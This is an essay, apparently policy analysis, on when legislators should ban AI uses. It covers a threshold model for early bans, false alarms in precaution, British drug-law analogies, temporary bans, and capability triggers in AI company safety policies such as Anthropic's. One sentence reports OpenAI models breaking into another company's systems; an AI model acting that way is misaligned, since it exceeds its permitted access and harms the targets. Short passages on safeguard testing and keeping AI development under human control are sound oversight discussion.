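Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with AI, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules help produce it. They list 15 such rules, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

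Bommasani's group had called for much the same measures, including a registry, incident reporting and red-teaming, but did not say what role regulators should play. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the measures should be compulsory. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of making a company register a harmless model "practically negligible". That is probably true of registration, but less so of all 15 duties together.

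The two sides agree even more closely on bans. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. Neither side says how much evidence is enough.

### How likely must the harm be?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Let *p* be the probability that a harm appears if the use stays legal, *D* the damage it does before a reactive ban takes hold, and *C* the cost of banning a use that would have proved harmless. A legislator who waits can expect a loss of *pD*, and one who bans early can expect a loss of (1 − *p*)*C*. The early ban is better when

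*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Suppose *D* is €1,000 million. If a needless ban would cost €50 million, an early ban is worthwhile once the harm is about 5 percent likely. If it would cost €200 million, the threshold is about 17 percent. A needless ban that costs €50 million a year will cost €200 million if legislators take four years to repeal it.

The model assumes that an early ban prevents all of *D* and that a euro of damage counts the same whoever suffers it. It also leaves out any good the use would have done before a reactive ban ended it. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

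| Situation | Threshold if *C* is €50 million | Threshold if *C* is €200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case, *D* is €1,000 million | 5 percent | 17 percent |
| Lasting harm raises *D* to €3,000 million | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| Users switch to something 60 percent as damaging | 11 percent | 33 percent |
| The ban prevents only a tenth of the damage | 33 percent | 67 percent |

The threshold for an early ban is lower when the harm is irreversible, because a late ban cannot undo it. Sexual deepfakes keep circulating after the tool that made them is gone, so *D* has to include the damage they do for years afterwards.

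Displacement raises the threshold for an early ban. If a state bans AI therapy, some people will turn to a general chatbot that no clinician has tested. They may do so even if the banned product was harmless, which adds to *C*. If the substitute is as damaging as the original, an early ban is never worthwhile.

A ban that can't be enforced is usually worse than one that merely displaces the use, because only honest companies obey it. Society loses most of the use's benefits but prevents little of its harm. A legislator who cannot name the authority that would enforce a ban should therefore want much better evidence before voting for it.

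Only the ratio of *C* to *D* matters, which helps explain why some bans need so little evidence. The Commission had almost no evidence of subliminal manipulation in 2021, but a needless ban on it would have done almost no harm. Tools built to undress people in photographs were already being used against women in 2019, so *p* was effectively 1. *C* was also close to zero, so no reasonable threshold would have justified waiting.

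How quickly a legislature can act also matters. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the damage from delay often multiplies when a failure in one system spreads to others. Suppose a harm does €1 million of damage in its first month and the monthly damage then doubles each month. The total is €63 million after six months and €4,095 million after twelve. If *C* is €200 million, a legislature that can stop the harm within six months should ban early only if the harm is at least 76 percent likely. For a legislature that needs a year, the threshold is just under 5 percent. Damage rarely doubles for that long, but slow legislatures have more reason to act early than fast ones.

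Estimates of *p* are unreliable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability that highly advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. But a government that waits is still acting as if *p* were below the threshold. Working out the threshold at least shows whether disagreement about *p* matters. If estimates range from 20 to 60 percent and the threshold is 5 percent, legislators don't need to settle on one, because every estimate is above the threshold.

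### Learning before deciding

The model includes only two choices, banning now or waiting for the harm, but a government can also study the use first. Suppose *C* is €200 million, *D* is €1,000 million, and a free one-year study would show for certain whether the use is harmful. If a tenth of the damage would occur during that year, studying first is better than banning at once unless the harm is more than 67 percent likely. If nine tenths would occur in that year, that threshold falls to 18 percent. Real studies cost money and often end without a clear answer, so these figures overstate the value of studying first.

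In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that such a society should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. They found that applying the same rules to every industry helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively concluded that slower deployment is probably better. They also concluded, again tentatively, that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors could work best. The restrictions would therefore accompany a general slowdown rather than replace it.

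Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by doing from learning by waiting. People learn about a technology by developing and using it, but may be unable to undo what they have done. Waiting is safer but postpones the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on development or use that regulators adjust as they learn, and prove that such a limit is robust to differences in what companies want and how they learn.

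They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in "giant AI experiments" now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, and attacks with AI agents rose sharply that autumn. These events show that a judgement based on the absence of significant harm so far can go out of date within months. A pause in 2023 might still have been wrong, because it would also have delayed benefits.

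A pause also does little good if nobody learns anything from it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines pauses when regulators do not know how productive safety research will be. They can end the pause after a fixed time without knowing how much risk will remain, or wait until the risk is acceptable without knowing how long that will take.

Governments can avoid some of the guesswork by making companies pay for harm afterwards. Gans concludes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It works poorly when nobody can find a website's owner or when money can't undo the injury. Liability can also discourage useful work. In an earlier paper, Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after courts or legislators seemed likely to extend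 product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of what patients lost, but the example shows that *C* can include products nobody has invented yet.

### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This position doesn't match either side of the earlier dispute. They therefore want a broad set of defences, and they call *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source, the most neglected.

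Kapoor and Narayanan had made the argument more fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think a restriction needs a stronger justification if it comes before any harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal government process. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

These criteria count more heavily against capability bans than against use bans. The US Department of Commerce acted alone when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and the order burdened the company and its customers because other people might misuse the models. The EU's ban on purpose-built nudification tools followed years of harm, applies to the companies that sell the tools, and went through the Parliament and the Council.

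Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages, and it criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Officials could hardly have included those industries in their estimate of *C*. This history is a good reason to be wary of banning general-purpose technology in advance, though it has little bearing on a product with one harmful purpose.

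In the threshold model, resilience reduces *D*. If better defences halved the damage, to €500 million, the thresholds would rise from 5 and 17 percent to 9 and 29 percent. Resilience also helps when forecasters predict the wrong attacker. For example, Britain's cybersecurity agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the cyberattacks it saw in autumn 2026.

But experts had recommended the same practice in 2018, and many organisations still had not adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not good at. Resilience also works better for some harms than others. A hospital can patch its software, but there is no comparable fix for a girl whose classmates have seen a fake nude picture of her. Schools and platforms can remove the picture quickly and support her,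 which is worth doing, but much of the harm remains.

### How often are alarms false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged false alarms in health and environmental policy and confirmed four. They counted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk was not real. The finding bears on an argument critics of precaution often make, that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist.

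| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

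The swine flu case shows how much harm a reasonable mistake can do. In early 1976, twelve soldiers in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease that seemed to be linked to the vaccine, including six deaths.

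Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms should not stop governments from taking warranted precautions. Their study gives good reason to distrust critics' lists of needless regulation, but it is much weaker evidence about how often precaution goes wrong. They began with cases that somebody had already called false alarms, so they would have missed any needless rule that nobody had complained about. They also did not count all the precautionary measures governments had taken. Four out of 88 is therefore not an estimate of the probability that a new ban will prove needless.

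If half of the 32 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. The chapter draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), to which Cox (2007) made a more basic objection in *Regulatory False Positives*. Cox argued that the study labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that such judgements are partly subjective, and they published their classification so that others could check it.

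The results are also harder to apply to AI because none of the four false alarms was a straightforward ban on an existing use. Swine flu led to a vaccination campaign, and fear of a crop disease led the US Department of Agriculture to have more maize planted. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning. Food irradiation came closest to a ban, as American regulators withdrew one permission in 1968 and were slow to grant others.

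The needless warning on saccharin lasted from 1977 to 2000, although Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch such regulation quickly. They argue more convincingly that consumers lost little from the delay in food irradiation, because producers could make food safer in other ways, such as better hygiene. Employers likewise lose little from a ban on emotion recognition at work, since managers can ask employees how they feel. Some patients would lose more from a ban on AI therapy because their alternative is a long wait.

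Saccharin is the same chemical it was in 1977, so scientists could keep studying it until they knew whether it was harmful. An AI product may change several times during one study, and showing that an old version was harmless is only weak evidence that a new one is. A more useful study for AI would start with every ban and serious warning from a given year, including the forgotten ones, and follow them for a decade.

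## Can a law be written so that it depends less on foresight?

To weigh an early ban against a late one, legislators must already have a particular use in mind. Often they don't, so some lawyers would prefer a ban that works even when nobody has predicted the next harmful product. Legislators can draft a ban in five main ways. All five still require some foresight, but each changes what legislators have to predict or leaves more for somebody else to decide later.

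| Design | What legislators must predict | Who decides later | How certain the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of banned uses | Each harmful use | The legislature | High |
| General clause that bans an outcome | Only which outcomes are unacceptable | Regulators and courts, case by case | Low until there are rulings |
| Ban on a whole group of similar things | Which members of the group deserve an exemption | Courts in borderline cases, and whoever can add exemptions | High for typical cases, low for unusual ones |
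| Trigger fixed in advance | A measurement that will change when the danger grows | Whoever takes the measurement | High for a simple number, low for a judgement |
| Temporary ban | How long it will take to learn enough | Whoever can renew it | High until the expiry date |

### The closed list, and who may extend it

Article 5 of the AI Act is a closed list of ten entries, so a company that reads it can usually tell whether it is selling something illegal. A common objection is that such a list omits whatever its drafters did not foresee. Vági adds that legislators must then keep explaining and amending the list, or leave it inadequate.

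One way is to let a regulator extend the law's list of uses, as the AI Act does for high-risk uses in Annex III. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use by *delegated act*, a legal measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The use must fall within one of the annex's existing areas and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the uses already listed. Adding a ban to Article 5, by contrast, takes a Commission proposal, negotiations and a vote in both the Parliament and the Council.

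The faster procedure is not much use yet. According to the same annotated text, Article 7 itself applies from 2 December 2027, because the omnibus postponed that whole part of the Act. By then, less than two years of the Commission's first five-year mandate will remain.

Legislators had a legal reason to keep the power to ban for themselves. The EU's treaties let them delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on patrols at sea borders because they involved political choices and could interfere with fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved. A ban on an AI use plausibly requires the legislature's involvement too. The EU describes its 2026 bans as justified interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business.

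Politics was probably a reason too. Governments had bargained hard over when their police could use live face recognition, and were unlikely to let the Commission rewrite the result. When legislators reopened the Act in 2026, they gave the Commission new powers over matters such as technical codes and overlapping product rules, but none over Article 5.

Giving the Commission that power would probably not have produced a ban on nudification tools sooner, because members of the Parliament and several governments pushed for one before the Commission did. Delegating power speeds up a ban only if the regulator is more willing to act than the legislature.

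### Banning an outcome

American law has had a general clause of this kind since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce without listing them, so it can cover technologies that lawmakers did not predict. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission used the clause against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The company agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years.

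But the chain had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the order came after the harm. With a general clause, legislators don't have to foresee a product, but regulators usually still apply the clause only after people have been harmed.

Companies object that they cannot tell in advance what a general clause forbids. Cautious firms may drop useful products while careless firms carry on. Legislators can reduce this problem by combining the clause with a list of banned practices. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices named 31 practices that are always illegal and added a general test for everything else. Regulators could also warn a company first and fine it only if it continues.

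Article 5's ban on manipulation already works somewhat like a general clause, because it covers many techniques as long as they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This breadth also makes it less certain how the ban will be applied, and the Commission is still waiting to see whether national authorities will use it against scams.

Almost any general clause about dignity or privacy would have covered DeepNude in 2019, but a regulator would still have had to decide that a website selling fake nudes was worth pursuing.

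### Banning a whole group: the British drug experiment

In drug law, Britain has tested closed lists, temporary orders and group bans on the same problem. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 lists controlled substances, so chemists slightly altered banned molecules and sold the results as "legal highs". By the time ministers had listed one new substance, another was on sale.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the approach, so legislators no longer had to predict the next drug. It banned the production and supply of anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", meaning anything that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines are exempt, and possession is an offence only in prison.

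The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), the government's official evaluation, found mixed results.

| | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Within six months, 31 shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the substances; most British websites had closed or withdrawn them before the ban began | Street dealers became the main source, and new substances kept appearing |
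| Use | It fell considerably among adults, mostly because of people aged 16 to 24 | It showed no clear change among under-16s and continued or rose in prisons |
| Harm | Enquiries to the poisons service fell, as did deaths in England and Wales | Deaths rose in Scotland, and the substances became stronger |

In its evaluation, the Home Office concluded that the ban had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, a group that campaigns for drug reform, called that evaluation an admission of "extensive failure" (*Psychoactive substances act*, 2018). *An evaluation of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Burgess, 2021) also argues that the ban failed to meet its goals.

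These verdicts differ partly because the ban worked well against open sales but badly against hidden ones, and readers disagree about which matters more. The Home Office was also judging its own law, and it admits that it had no comparison group because the ban covered the whole country at once. Before the ban, calls to the poisons service had already started falling, and shops in Scotland and Northern Ireland had largely stopped selling the substances after officials used existing powers. In Northern Ireland those powers came from consumer protection law, which suggests that a more general law can sometimes have much the same effect.

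The wide definition did not end legal arguments either. Defendants claimed that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) was an exempt medicine, and later that it was not psychoactive. The Court of Appeal rejected the first argument in 2017 and the second in 2018. Prosecutors still need a laboratory match for each substance and evidence that the substance is psychoactive.

Ministers kept listing drugs one by one after the blanket ban. They added a group of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016 and another 29 drugs the following June, because the older law has heavier penalties and also covers possession. They added nitrous oxide in 2023. The blanket ban thus became a first layer of control, and the list imposed stricter control on substances whose dangers are better documented.

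Burgess's deeper objection is that a blanket ban conflicts with the principle that criminal law should prevent harm, since sellers can go to prison without anyone showing that their product is dangerous. Exemptions are the standard reply. The Home Office found no evidence that the ban had damaged any exempt trade, and ministers had not needed to change the exemptions. That is reassuring about products people already valued, but it is weak evidence about harmless substances that nobody developed because of the ban.

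### Where the comparison fails for software

Some of the British experience probably applies to AI. Nudification websites that advertise openly resemble the shops that sold legal highs, and authorities can probably close them more easily than they can reach people who share tools in private groups.

The exemptions are much harder to copy. People had been drinking alcohol and coffee for centuries, so Parliament could name most of the acceptable substances on a short list. A ban on every AI system capable of writing malware would need exemptions for coding assistants, security testing and products nobody has invented yet. Legislators would have to predict good uses instead of harmful ones, which may be no easier. San Francisco's supervisors, for example, banned a group of technologies and overlooked that the ban covered their employees' phones.

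Chemical tests don't work well for AI models either. Two samples of the same pure substance have the same effects, but a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and any further training. Its developer can also change it overnight. And while a dealer has to restock, a downloaded model can be copied endlessly for free.

Software is in one respect easier to regulate by group than chemicals are. Chemists could escape a list because it described molecules rather than effects, and developers can escape a ban on a particular technique in the same way. But changing the technique does not help if the ban describes the harmful result. The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent covers any AI system that makes them, whatever its technique. Legislators avoided banning ordinary image generators by allowing those with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A group ban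 on software is therefore safest when it names a narrow result that almost nobody has a good reason to want.

### Temporary bans

Britain can also ban a drug for 12 months while its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs studies the harm. These temporary orders cover import, production and supply, but not possession. Ministers can act before the evidence is complete, and they must decide again by a set date.

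Critics of temporary bans expect officials to keep renewing them. In 2016, ministers extended both orders that came up for renewal, one on seven stimulants related to methylphenidate and one on the drug methiopropamine. Both bans became permanent in 2017. The Home Office says the evidence of harm justified this. Two cases are too few to show whether ministers renew such orders out of habit.

New York State provides a better example for AI. In December 2020 it suspended the use of face recognition and other biometric technology in schools and ordered a study. After the study appeared in 2023, the state's education commissioner narrowed the ban, prohibiting face recognition permanently but letting school districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. Legislators had tied the suspension to a specific study, so somebody had to produce evidence before the decision.

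An expiry date also limits the damage from a mistaken ban. A needless ban that expires after one year does about a quarter as much damage as one that legislators take four years to repeal, so a lower probability of harm from the AI use is enough to justify a ban that expires.

Temporary orders can interfere with other laws. In December 2016 the British advisers recommended one for a synthetic opioid and several sedatives. The Home Office reports that the minister refused because moving the drugs out of the blanket ban would have made it legal to possess them in prison. Ministers made no new temporary orders between the start of the blanket ban and the evaluation in 2018. With AI, a company might also wait for the ban to expire, or change its product so much that the study no longer applies.

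### Triggers in company safety policies

A *trigger* is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a restriction into force when met. Triggers are attractive because people can agree on the consequence before anyone knows which company will bear it. The AI Act uses a simple trigger for duties on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can change that number by delegated act. The rule is easy to understand, but the amount of computation used in training is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do.

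AI companies have tried to base triggers on a model's abilities instead. Anthropic published the first such safety framework in 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty. But each company sets its own thresholds, and in California it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

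Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company has a separate document for complying with these laws. The policy's threshold for automated research is a useful test of whether triggers work. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided the increase is plausibly due to automation and progress is likely to accelerate further.

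"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold improvement. Two years of progress would then be a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so the threshold would be reaching that in a single year.

Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly.

| Date | Change or decision |
|---|---|
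| March 2025 | Sets two levels, one for automating the work of a junior researcher and one for dramatic acceleration |
| 10 February 2026 | Decides that its newest model has not reached the lower level, but says this is increasingly hard to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | Replaces both levels with a single threshold based on the higher one |
| April 2026 | Specifies that progress must double, not researchers' productivity |
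| July 2026 | Excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows |
| 10 November 2026 | Announces that it has met the threshold |

In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like", and two weeks later it dropped the level it was struggling to rule out, which looks bad. The later changes mostly clarified a concept that the company says "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even so, outsiders can have little certainty about a trigger whose wording changes three times in six months.

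Anthropic announced in a filing to the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold, a judgment it based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's website. Relying on expectations is sensible, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But it also means that the decision depends on a forecast outsiders cannot check.

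Outside measurement did not settle the matter either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as normal, just under the required 2. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

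### What happens when a company reaches its threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain that this commitment implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, although an escape clause let the company relax its standards if competitors did not match them. The new policy drops the implied pause.

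Reaching the threshold now commits Anthropic to other measures. It must keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish reports that outsiders review. It also had to become better than the participants in its public reward programme at finding ways around its own safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met that last goal on 6 October, five weeks before announcing that it had reached the threshold.

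The policy requires Anthropic to delay development only in special cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build an equally capable model. Otherwise, the company decides whether to delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks for the company's next model.

Anthropic argues in its defence that one company's pause would let less careful developers take the lead, and that a severe consequence gives a company a reason not to admit it has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund worried about losing the pause, but came to prefer honesty about what the company would do to a promise it was unlikely to keep. Anthropic later declared the threshold met after making the consequences milder, which fits the argument about incentives. One case cannot prove that argument, and a trigger is of limited use if companies admit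 reaching it only because it restricts them very little.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders aren't guaranteed advance notice. By early November the company was already considering another amendment, intended to keep the development of its most advanced models under human control, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report.

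The main objection to these triggers is that the same company writes the condition, measures it and can rewrite it. A law could separate these jobs by fixing the consequence, having an independent body take the measurement, and making any change to the threshold wait several months. Anthropic's policy says third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, and suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and have milder consequences. Amodei wants legislation to include outside testing and speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. None of this solves the problem of measurement, but it would stop a company from resolving every doubt in its own favour.

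Triggers are easier to write for common harms that somebody already counts. In 2024, for instance, the British Parliament could have passed a ban on purpose-built tools for making child abuse images, to take effect if the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made material doubled within a year. The charity's count for the first ten months of 2025 was more than double the count for the same period of 2024, which would have met that condition. The ban would still have come after the harm, but it would not have needed a scandal to prompt it. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting, so an official might have had to confirm the increase before the ban took effect.
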